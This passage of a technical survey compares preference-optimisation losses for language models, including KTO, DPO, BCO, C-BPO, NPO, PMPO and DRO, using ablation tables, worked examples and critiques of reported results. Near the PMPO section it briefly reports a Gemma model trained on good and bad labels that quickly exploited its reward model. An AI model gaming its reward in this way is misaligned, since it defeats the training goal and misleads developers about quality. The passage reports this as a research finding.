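| Version | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Logarithmic curve, $\log\sigma$, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference model, $\lambda_D=1.75$ | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
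| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

Changing the curve made the biggest difference. When KTO used DPO's logarithmic curve, it scored almost the same as DPO on all three benchmarks. KTO's advantage in this run therefore seems to come mostly from its curve flattening for badly contradicted labels, and very little from using single responses. This suggests that a paired loss with a sigmoid curve, like the one Nishimori and colleagues tested, might close much of the gap, but Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't include one.

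With a linear value function, a response's weight in the gradient never shrinks, however far its log-ratio has moved. The BBH score of 6.1 shows that this can badly damage a model. The model's AlpacaEval score was still higher than DPO's, so someone who checked only chat quality would have missed the damage.

Fixing the reference point at zero had the smallest effect. The paper doesn't recommend doing so in this case, because Zephyr's starting model was trained on a different dataset, UltraChat. Even so, the 4-point drop on GSM8K could be due to chance.

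Dropping the reference model saves memory. The loss then compares a response's log-probability with the average log-probability of the policy's own responses. This version beat DPO on these three benchmarks, but it needed careful weighting. Moving $\lambda_D$ from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2 lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by several points. The paper says that this version strictly outperforms ORPO, a paired loss that also has no reference model, but its full results show a tie on HumanEval and ORPO ahead on TydiQA.

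### Code with a label for each function

Code suits single good or bad labels because a program can assign them by running the code. The label usually covers a whole solution, though, so if three functions are correct and the fourth has a bug, KTO makes all four less likely.

Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, label each function separately. A large code model rewrites a known correct solution as several functions and writes unit tests for each. The model in training gets this program with the function bodies removed and writes eight versions of it. To test one of the model's functions, the researchers insert it into the correct program, so bugs elsewhere can't affect the result. They train with the usual KTO loss for the whole program plus a KTO loss for each function, based on the log-ratio of that function's tokens.

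They trained three chat-tuned code models for one epoch, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for KTO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Starting model | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
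| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 11.5 per cent over ordinary KTO on BigCodeBench Hard for the smallest model, which is one more problem solved out of 148. The 3B model's gain is two problems. The improvement appeared on both benchmarks with three random seeds, so it's probably real, though small. Ordinary KTO and DPO performed about equally.

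The labels are very informative. When Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs and replaced the functions labelled bad with correct ones, 74.9 per cent of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of functions labelled good fixed only 1.2 per cent. Some programs passed all their original tests despite containing a function labelled bad, often because those tests missed an edge case. When the researchers ignored the labels that conflicted with the test results, nearly all of the gain disappeared.

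They also tried replacing the unit tests with judgements from GPT-5.4 mini. It labelled about 48 per cent of passing functions as bad, but only about 6 per cent of failing functions as good. Training on these labels gave worse models.

### Diffusion language models

All the losses so far use the probability of a response, which an ordinary language model gives exactly. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response and fills in many tokens at a time, in varying orders. Calculating the exact probability is then impractical, so *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* uses an estimate.

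The method masks $l$ randomly chosen tokens in a response of $L$ tokens, adds up the model's log-probabilities for the masked tokens, and multiplies the sum by $L/l$. If it masks 20 tokens of a 100-token response and their log-probabilities sum to −15, the estimate is −75. The average over many random masks is a lower bound on the true log-probability. KTO's log-ratio becomes the policy's estimate minus the reference model's. This estimated log-ratio can be too high or too low, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound. Using the same masks for both models cancels some of the random error.

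The method also changes the reference point to the average log-ratio of the actual responses in the batch, because estimating it from mismatched responses would require many more masked passes. Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided using the actual responses because people often choose them for being especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. But when a batch has equal numbers of good and bad responses, its average has the advantage of being equally far from both groups' averages. If those are +3 and −13, for example, the reference point is −5, which is 8 nats from each. KTO's usual reference point can't fall below zero, so the good responses would average at most 3 nats above it and the bad ones at least 13 nats below.

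The researchers used KTO to train LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, on two datasets. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the trained model beat the original 65.9 per cent of the time on a mixture of 13,500 labelled responses, and 62.3 per cent of the time on UltraFeedback. A second judge gave similar results. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points in three settings. On GSM8K, the model trained on UltraFeedback improved from 79.5 to 82.8, while four other benchmarks changed by less than a point. The researchers did not train a model with a paired loss on the same data, so these results show that KTO works on a diffusion model but not whether it works better than DPO.

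The original experiments also removed part of each class in turn, adjusting the weights to keep the total weight of good and bad responses equal. Removing good responses lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones. Reweighting can't replace the variety of the missing examples, so when labels are scarce, collecting more good responses is probably the better use of effort.

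## Correcting for good and bad labels collected on different prompts

Suppose a deployed chatbot writes well but codes badly. Users give most of their thumbs up to its letters and stories and most of their thumbs down to its programs. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, the documentation for a method explained below, uses this example to warn that good and bad labels often come from different kinds of prompt. Say there are 1,000 labels of each kind:

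| Topic | Good labels | Bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 |
| Coding | 200 | 800 |

A loss on single labels can fall here just because the policy learns to tell the topics apart. At the start of training, every response has equal weight in the gradient, so the 800 bad programs outweigh the 200 good ones, and whatever programs have in common becomes less likely. Because the probabilities of all answers to a coding prompt add up to one, the lost probability moves to unusual answers, such as a paragraph of advice with no code. Meanwhile, bad writing becomes more likely along with good writing.

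Paired losses are mostly unaffected, because anything the two responses share cancels out of the margin. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tests this kind of effect in a toy experiment that adds a bonus to both responses' scores on some prompts. Without the bonus, paired and single-label losses were equally accurate. KTO's reference point helps little, because all the prompts in a batch share one estimate.

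*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction called BCO. It uses a different loss, a different reference point and weights that balance the topics.

### Cross-entropy as an upper bound on the DPO loss

BCO treats the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. The implicit reward $\beta r$ is the log-odds that a response is good. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log\sigma(\beta r)$ for a good response and $-\log\sigma(-\beta r)$ for a bad one.

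If someone splits a pair into a good and a bad response, the sum of their cross-entropies is always greater than the pair's DPO loss. Write $u$ for the implicit reward of the preferred response and $v$ for that of the rejected one. Then

$$-\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-v)=\log\big[(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{v})\big]=\log\big(1+e^{-(u-v)}+e^{-u}+e^{v}\big)$$

The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-(u-v)})$, the same expression without its last two terms. Both terms are positive, so cross-entropy is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and a low cross-entropy guarantees a low DPO loss.

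But the bound can be very loose. If the log-ratios are −30 nats for the preferred response and −60 nats for the rejected one, and $\beta=0.1$, then $u=-3$ and $v=-6$. The DPO loss is 0.05, but the cross-entropy is 3.05, nearly all of it from the preferred response. Both log-ratios often fall like this in normal training, as earlier sections showed.

Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a constant $\delta$ from every implicit reward. This leaves the difference $u-v$ unchanged, so the bound still holds, and the two extra terms become $e^{-(u-\delta)}+e^{v-\delta}$. Their sum is smallest at the midpoint $\delta=(u+v)/2$, where the two terms are equal. In the example, the midpoint is −4.5, and the shift reduces the cross-entropy from 3.05 to 0.40.

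With unpaired data there are no pairs to take midpoints of, so BCO uses one $\delta$ for all responses:

$$\delta=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\beta r]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\beta r]\Big)$$

It tracks this with a moving average over batches. This reward shift serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point, but it can be negative and is calculated from the labelled responses instead of mismatched ones. The diffusion method in the previous section made a similar change.

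An upper bound need not have its minimum in the same place as the loss beneath it, and this one doesn't. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers A to B, and someone splits each comparison into a good and a bad label. Cross-entropy is lowest when each response's shifted reward equals the log-odds of its good labels, which are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for A and minus that for B. The best margin is then

$$h=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

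or twice DPO's. At $p=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 27.7 nats instead of 13.9 (assuming unlabelled responses can absorb the change in probability). Doubling $\beta$ would remove the difference in this case. If the labels are unanimous, BCO has no finite target at all, so it gives no protection against the drift that IPO was designed to prevent.

### Reweighting the bad responses

The proof assumes that each good response is paired with a bad response to the same prompt. When users supply the labels, the good and bad responses have different distributions of prompts, and the sum of their losses no longer bounds the DPO loss on any set of pairs. Jung and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the bad responses so that their distribution of prompts matches that of the good responses.

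Let $p_+(x)$ and $p_-(x)$ be how often prompt $x$ occurs among the good and bad examples. Multiplying the loss of each bad response by the density ratio, $p_+(x)/p_-(x)$, gives the average that bad responses would have had on the good examples' prompts. Nobody can count how often each prompt occurs, because most occur once. But a small classifier can learn to predict from a prompt whether its label is good. If it gives a probability of $s(x)$, and there are $n_+$ good and $n_-$ bad examples in its training data, Bayes' rule gives

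$$w(x)=\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}=\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}\cdot\frac{n_-}{n_+}$$

The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta r-\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[-w(x)\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r)\big]$$

In the opening example, the classifier should give writing prompts an 80 per cent chance of a good label and coding prompts 20 per cent. There are equal numbers of good and bad labels, so the weights are $0.8/0.2=4$ and $0.2/0.8=0.25$. TRL's experimental BCO trainer offers this reweighting as an option and by default keeps every weight between 0.5 and 10. The last column shows the effect of these limits.

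| Topic | Total weight of good responses | Weight per bad response | Total weight of bad responses | The same with TRL's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 4 | 800 | 800 |
| Coding | 200 | 0.25 | 200 | 400 |

The exact weights balance good and bad programs within each topic, so features that all programs share no longer get a net push up or down at the start of training. A program now needs an approval rate above 20 per cent, the average for its topic, to become more likely. With TRL's limits, bad programs still outweigh good ones by two to one, and the threshold is 33 per cent. `min_density_ratio` is worth lowering when topics are this lopsided.

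Reweighting the bad responses lowers the total weight of coding from 1,000 to 400 and raises that of writing from 1,000 to 1,600, so the topic that needs the most improvement gets less training than before. Reweighting the good responses instead, by 0.25 for writing and 4 for coding, would balance the topics equally well and put most of the weight on coding, but each good label on a program would count four times, including any mistaken ones. Reweighting also adds noise, so the 1,000 bad responses in the example give an average about as precise as 308 equally weighted ones.

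The method fails on prompts that received only one kind of label. If users disliked every translation, the density ratio for translation prompts is zero, and the loss discards the model's worst failures. TRL's lower limit on the ratio preserves half the weight of these bad translations, but there are no good translations to balance them. If users liked every recipe, there are no bad recipes to reweight, so training makes every recipe more likely.

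An individual prompt usually has only one label, good or bad, because a user usually rates one answer to a question that nobody else has asked in the same words. The classifier must therefore be simple enough to group similar prompts together. If it memorised its training prompts, it would give those with bad labels weights near zero. TRL trains it on embeddings, vectors that represent each prompt's content, and uses 1,024 prompts by default.

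### What approval rates leave out

A low approval rate in one topic may also reflect which users choose to click. Suppose 1,000 coding conversations produce 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Those counts would result if half the answers were good and 4 per cent of satisfied users and 6 per cent of dissatisfied users responded. They would also result if 80 per cent of the answers were good and the response rates were 2.5 and 15 per cent. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, faced this problem when estimating a chatbot's overall quality from simulated feedback. Statistical models given little information about response rates missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model given rough outside information about those rates was off by 4 to 13 points.

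This matters less for training than for measurement. The policy has to give some answer to a coding prompt, so it makes sense to raise the probability of the better answers within the topic whichever explanation is right. But BCO's weights depend only on the prompt, so they can't correct for differences in how often two answers to the same prompt get feedback.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for that in a separate reward model. Their feedback consists of actions such as copying an answer, which never produce a definite bad label. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is in a situation where copying makes sense. One network estimates the chance that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the chance that the situation is one where copying makes sense.

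Suppose a factual answer and a conversational answer each have a 60 per cent chance of being liked, before we know whether users copied them. If users copy 90 per cent of the factual answers they like, an uncopied factual answer has only a 13 per cent chance of having been liked. If they copy 10 per cent of the conversational answers they like, an uncopied conversational answer has a 57 per cent chance. The reward model trains on these probabilities instead of on a bad label for both answers.

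Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. However, the two networks enter the training objectives symmetrically. If 60 per cent of users like an answer and 10 per cent of those copy it, the data are the same as if 10 per cent liked it and 60 per cent of those copied it. Copying alone therefore can't show which network has learned quality. Telling them apart requires other information, such as how often satisfied users copy each kind of answer.

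### The experiments with BCO

In the 2024 draft of their paper, Jung and colleagues tested BCO on StableLM-2 1.6B and Mistral 7B. They built single-label datasets that varied in how many prompts had both a good and a bad label. In some of these runs, the model trained with KTO performed worse than the model it started from, which is consistent with the policy learning about topics instead of quality.

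In their ablation, the full method raised the win rate from 12.18 to 16.16 per cent. Adding the last component raised it from 14.60 to 16.16 per cent according to the table, but from 21.59 to 25.09 according to the text. Those are gains of 1.6 and 3.5 points, so it's unclear how much the last component contributed.

Jung and colleagues left out the density ratio when they published the paper at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They also replaced the draft's experiments with new ones on four Llama and Qwen models. The thin evidence for the part of BCO that deals with mismatched prompts therefore comes mainly from the draft.

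The published experiments mostly test the reward shift. On two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, BCO performed about as well as DPO. KTO and plain cross-entropy, with $\delta=0$, beat supervised fine-tuning but generally did worse than DPO.

Jung and colleagues blame KTO's rule that the reference point can't be negative. If the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, the average log-ratio of the labelled responses should fall as the policy learns, but a reference point of zero keeps it from falling. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Capybara, KTO's reference point soon fell to zero, and KTO and plain cross-entropy ended much closer to the reference model than DPO and BCO did. These results support the explanation, though a lower $\beta$ or a higher learning rate might also have moved KTO further from the reference model.

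For a test closer to user feedback, they chose HelpSteer2, whose prompts mostly come from real conversations. Each response has a helpfulness score on a five-point scale. They labelled responses with the top score good and all others bad, which made 39 per cent of 14,442 responses good. For DPO, they paired the two responses to each prompt. The table shows results for two chat models.

| Model and benchmark | Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | BCO |
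|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.17 | 8.19 | 8.24 | 8.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 26.0 | 30.3 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 26.9 | 29.5 | 20.4 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench | 8.43 | 8.40 | 8.48 | 8.30 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 47.7 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 50.6 |

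BCO beat KTO in every row, but its leads over DPO are small, and Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about 2 points. The text says BCO beats the other methods on everything except AlpacaEval, where only IPO clearly does better, but it omits that the starting Qwen model also outscored BCO on AlpacaEval. On Llama, IPO oddly had the best AlpacaEval score but by far the worst Arena-Hard score, and its Arena-Hard answers were only about half as long as the starting model's.

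KTO may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper reports setting $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad responses, to 1.58 to compensate for the shortage of good labels. But bad responses were already the majority, so this makes the imbalance worse. The good responses would have had only 0.4 times the total weight of the bad ones, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 1 to 1.5 times. The $\lambda_U$ may be a misprint for $\lambda_D$. KTO also ran at the same learning rate as DPO, though it usually needs a higher one.

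The results also conflict with the KTO paper's ablation, in which replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic one that BCO uses lowered the score on school mathematics by 11 points. That version kept KTO's reference point, so BCO's shift might recover those points. But Jung and colleagues measured chat quality, not mathematics, so these two papers don't show whether BCO would keep KTO's advantage in reasoning.

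### Other users' writing as bad examples

Personalisation is an extreme case of mismatched prompts. A developer who wants a model to write like a particular user can use that user's past texts as good responses, but has no bad ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses other people's texts as the bad responses. But those texts have many features that the target user's writing would share, such as correct grammar and the normal format of a product review, and ordinary KTO or BCO would train the model to avoid them all.

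Their method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier has good examples and a mixed pile but no certain bad ones. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the other users' texts could just as well have come from the target user. The average bad-label loss on the pile is then $\alpha$ times the loss on texts like the user's, plus $1-\alpha$ times the loss on the texts that really differ. Subtracting the first part leaves the second. With $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for BCO's losses on good and bad labels, the objective is

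$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell_+]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell_-]\Big)$$

Without the maximum with zero, the subtraction would give the user's own texts an extra upward push that never fades, much as in robust DPO. At $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the second term becomes zero once the user's texts are about 8 nats above the reference point and other people's texts are about 8 nats below it. After that, the model no longer learns to avoid other people's writing, though the first term keeps making the user's own texts more likely.

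To estimate $\alpha$, Ma and colleagues train a classifier to recognise the user's texts. If it gives an average probability of 0.8 to the user's unseen texts and 0.24 to other people's, $\alpha$ is 0.24/0.8, or 0.3. Strictly, this requires the pile of other people's texts to contain a random sample of the user's kind of text. They accept that it doesn't and treat $\alpha$ as a setting that reflects how much people's preferences overlap. In their tests, the best value of $\alpha$ was higher when the other users resembled the target user.

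They also change BCO's reference point to the midpoint of two moving averages, one for the user's texts and one for everyone else's. A joint average does drift, as they argue, towards whichever group has more examples in the batch, but BCO's published formula already gives the two groups equal weight, so the change mainly corrects implementations that pool them. The change helped most when the groups were unequal in size and the user had written little.

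The main experiment used Mistral 7B Instruct and five writing tasks. All the trained models in the table started from a model already tuned to the task on other people's data. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

| Task | Starting model | Fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
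| Reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than simple fine-tuning on all five tasks, and on headlines and titles they scored below the starting model. C-BPO used the same data from other users but beat fine-tuning on every task, so the subtraction seems to matter. KTO, BCO and C-BPO all used the same learning rate, though, so tuning may explain part of the gap between them. C-BPO also scored 0.006 to 0.020 higher than CoPE, a DPO-based method that generates its own rejected responses.

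Ma and colleagues found that more data from other users wasn't always better. When they used less than half of the target user's history, including 1.5 texts by other users for each of the target user's own gave worse results than including one. The method also needs other people's raw writing, so it can't be used where privacy rules keep each user's data on their own device.

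## Training with only good, only bad or numerically scored responses

C-BPO took its bad examples from other people's data because the target user had supplied only good ones. Many other datasets also contain only good or only bad examples. A company may have thousands of answers that its experts approved and none that they rejected, or a log of complaints and no praise. Other datasets have numerical scores, and a loss that uses only good and bad labels would discard most of that detail.

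### Only good examples

Supervised fine-tuning already learns from good responses, so another loss is useful for them only if it improves on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives every example the same weight throughout training. Without bad responses, KTO differs mainly by shrinking a response's weight as the response rises above the reference point. At $\beta=0.1$, a response 40 nats above that point keeps 7 per cent of its initial weight. At $\beta=0.01$ it keeps 96 per cent, which makes KTO almost the same as fine-tuning.

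Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods on the same good responses:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | KTO, β = 0.1 | KTO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| BBH | 33.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| TydiQA | 25.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

KTO at the lower $\beta$ behaved much like fine-tuning, as expected from the weights. At $\beta=0.1$ its average score was 1.4 points higher than fine-tuning's, but all of that gain came from GSM8K, and its average on the other five benchmarks was slightly lower. The fine-tuned model scored 1 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and may have stopped laying out its answers in the form the test expects. If so, KTO preserved that format because its updates shrank earlier, which is useful but has little to do with learning what makes an answer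 good.

The source of the good examples probably matters more than the loss. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred responses from two datasets. The model began with a length-adjusted win rate of 18.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Training on Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model, raised this to 23.0 per cent. Training instead on UltraFeedback, where even the preferred responses were worse than the model's own, lowered it to 9.8 per cent.

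One way around this is to take the good examples from the model itself. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, work out what fine-tuning then aims at. If the reference model wrote the responses and raters kept the good ones, the best fit is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

Suppose 90 per cent of raters approve of response A and 30 per cent approve of B. Fine-tuning on the approved samples triples the odds of A over B. Repeating this with samples from the new policy triples the odds again. Good labels alone can therefore keep improving a policy as long as someone keeps collecting and judging new responses, but a fixed dataset allows only one step.

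### Why bad examples alone can wreck a model

An obvious way to train on only bad examples is to lower their log-probability at every step. This is called gradient ascent because it increases the loss that fine-tuning decreases. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied it as a method of unlearning, where a developer tries to make a model forget part of its training data, such as someone's private details. Gradient ascent quickly reduced the model's general abilities to zero and made it write gibberish.

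A log-probability has no lower limit, and gradient ascent pushes it down just as hard when the response is already extremely unlikely. Suppose each step lowers a response's log-probability by 1 nat. After 30 steps, the response is about ten trillion times less likely, so for practical purposes the model will never write it. The next thousand steps achieve nothing useful, but they keep changing weights that the model also uses for everything else.

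Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the DPO loss and leaves out the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r)$$

Apart from the factor in front, the NPO loss is the same as the loss BCO gives a bad response when the reward shift is zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of $2\sigma(\beta r)$. The weight is 1 at the start of training and, at $\beta=0.1$, falls to 0.24 when the log-ratio reaches −20 nats and to 0.013 at −50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent, so a low $\beta$ removes the protection.

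NPO keeps lowering the response's probability at a slowing rate. Its loss can't fall below zero, but it has no minimum at any finite log-ratio. In the example above, where gradient ascent moves the log-ratio 1 nat per step, NPO at $\beta=0.1$ would take it to about −29 nats after 100 steps and −53 after 1,000, compared with −100 and −1,000 for gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

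Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They started with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had learned about all the authors, and tried to make it forget some of them. They then used a statistical test to compare its behaviour with that of a model trained without those authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning no clear difference, as meaningful forgetting.

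When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the data, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5 per cent, only versions of NPO passed the test. At 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's abilities. The retain loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the data the model should remember. With more weight on that loss, NPO passed even at 90 per cent. These comparisons used each method's best epoch, which favours unstable methods like gradient ascent, so NPO's advantage in a real run may be larger. However, passing the test meant a p-value above 0.05, which can't prove that two models behave alike.

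The best results came from combining bad examples with the retain loss. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the normal form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts.

Unlearning is also an easier goal than learning from thumbs-down labels. Once a model has forgotten an author, any fluent wrong answer about that author is acceptable. A user who gives a thumbs-down wants a better answer, but the label doesn't include one. NPO moves probability from the bad response to the model's next most likely responses, which may be bad in the same way.

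### Balancing the push with a KL penalty

Abdolmaleki and colleagues hold the policy in place with an opposing force. Their method, PMPO, maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 uses only good examples, setting it to 0 uses only bad ones, and setting it to 0.5 uses both equally. The KL divergence is in the opposite direction from RLHF's. It averages over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes very large if the policy stops generating something that the reference model generates often.

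The formula shows why this can work with bad labels alone. Suppose that a share $b$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt is bad, and that the bad examples are a sample of these. Apart from a constant, the KL term is $\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi$ over all the reference model's responses, good and bad. With $\alpha=0$, the objective then becomes

$$(\beta b-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]+\beta(1-b)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

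If $\beta=1/b$, the first term vanishes and only fine-tuning on the good responses remains. The policy learns what is good by subtraction, without needing anyone to label the good responses.

If half the responses to a prompt are bad, the right value is $\beta=2$, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues used for bad labels alone. With a higher value, the best policy still gives some bad responses (37.5 per cent of the time at $\beta=5$). A lower value pushes the log-probability of bad responses down without limit, and below 1 the objective puts more weight on lowering log-probabilities than on raising them. In their experiments with simulated robots, training on bad labels alone accordingly needed a $\beta$ above 1, and it could quickly collapse without the KL term. Training on good labels alone worked at any $\beta$ they tried. One value can't suit every prompt, because a prompt with 10 per cent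 bad responses would need $\beta=10$.

The clearest evidence for using bad labels comes from a fixed dataset of 140,000 attempts by a robot arm to stack objects. The first 40,000 were labelled, and imitation used all of them.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Good labels only | 27 |
| Imitation and good labels | 26 |
| Imitation and bad labels | 77 |
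| Imitation, good labels and bad labels | 93 |

Bad labels helped far more than good ones because the dataset contained many failures, and a model trained to imitate it copied them along with the successes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the two that a reward model scored highest were labelled good and the other two bad. Training on only the good or only the bad responses raised the reward, but training on both raised it fastest, and the result was competitive with DPO. However, the model trained on both was also the quickest to exploit the reward model, and its win rate against the original Gemma, as judged by GPT-4, fell partway through training.

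The method needs a good estimate of the KL term, which is fairly easy to get with a language model because one can compute the divergence exactly at each token and add up the results. It also needs the bad responses to be a sample of what the reference model writes, which is harder to ensure with real complaints. If the responses came from an older model or from unusual prompts, the subtraction no longer leaves only good responses.

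### Fitting scores with a value function

With a numerical score, each response can have its own finite target. As the first section showed, the best policy for a score $s$ satisfies $s=\beta\,[r^*+\log Z(x)]$. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels in paired losses, but a loss on single responses needs its value.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to learn it. Their method is direct reward optimisation (DRO). Writing $V(x)$ for $\beta\log Z(x)$, the loss is

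$$\tfrac12\big(s(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\,r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The network $V$ assigns a number to each prompt. It is a value function in the reinforcement learning sense and is unrelated to KTO's value curve. Training adjusts both networks to bring the difference to zero.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as scores of 1 and 0. If half the reference model's responses to a prompt are good and $\beta=0.1$, then

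$$V=0.1\,\log\frac{e^{10}+e^{0}}{2}=0.93$$

The target log-ratio is $(1-0.93)/0.1$, or about +0.7 nats, for good responses and −9.3 nats for bad ones. The probability of a good response rises from 50 per cent to nearly 100, and that of a bad one falls to nearly zero. Without $V$, the targets would be +10 nats for good responses and zero nats for bad ones. The first is impossible, since it would multiply the probability of good responses by 22,000.

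Richemond and colleagues prove that the correct policy and value function are the only pair that minimises the loss, provided the dataset can contain every response the reference model can write. The method is meant for data with one response per prompt, where this proof does little to ensure that the policy learns. If the value network memorises each prompt's score, the loss is zero even though the policy hasn't changed. Learning therefore depends on the value network being unable to memorise the scores, or on several responses sharing a prompt, as they could in the dataset Richemond and colleagues used.

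The researchers compared DRO with KTO on the UltraFeedback dataset, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 57.5 per cent with the larger one. KTO had less information to learn from, because the researchers turned each score into a good or bad label by comparing it with the average of its batch. They tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO and chose 5, the highest, so an even higher value might have done better. The results give some support for using scores rather than labels, but DRO's lead was smaller with the larger model.

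The main drawback is that the method needs a second network. When the policy and the value function shared one network, the win rate against the starting model dropped from 76.6 to 55.5 per cent. The value network gave a value for each token, and replacing these with one value for the whole batch lowered the win rate from 76.6 to 72.1 per cent. KTO makes a similar simplification by using a single reference point for each batch.

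### Turning scores into quantiles

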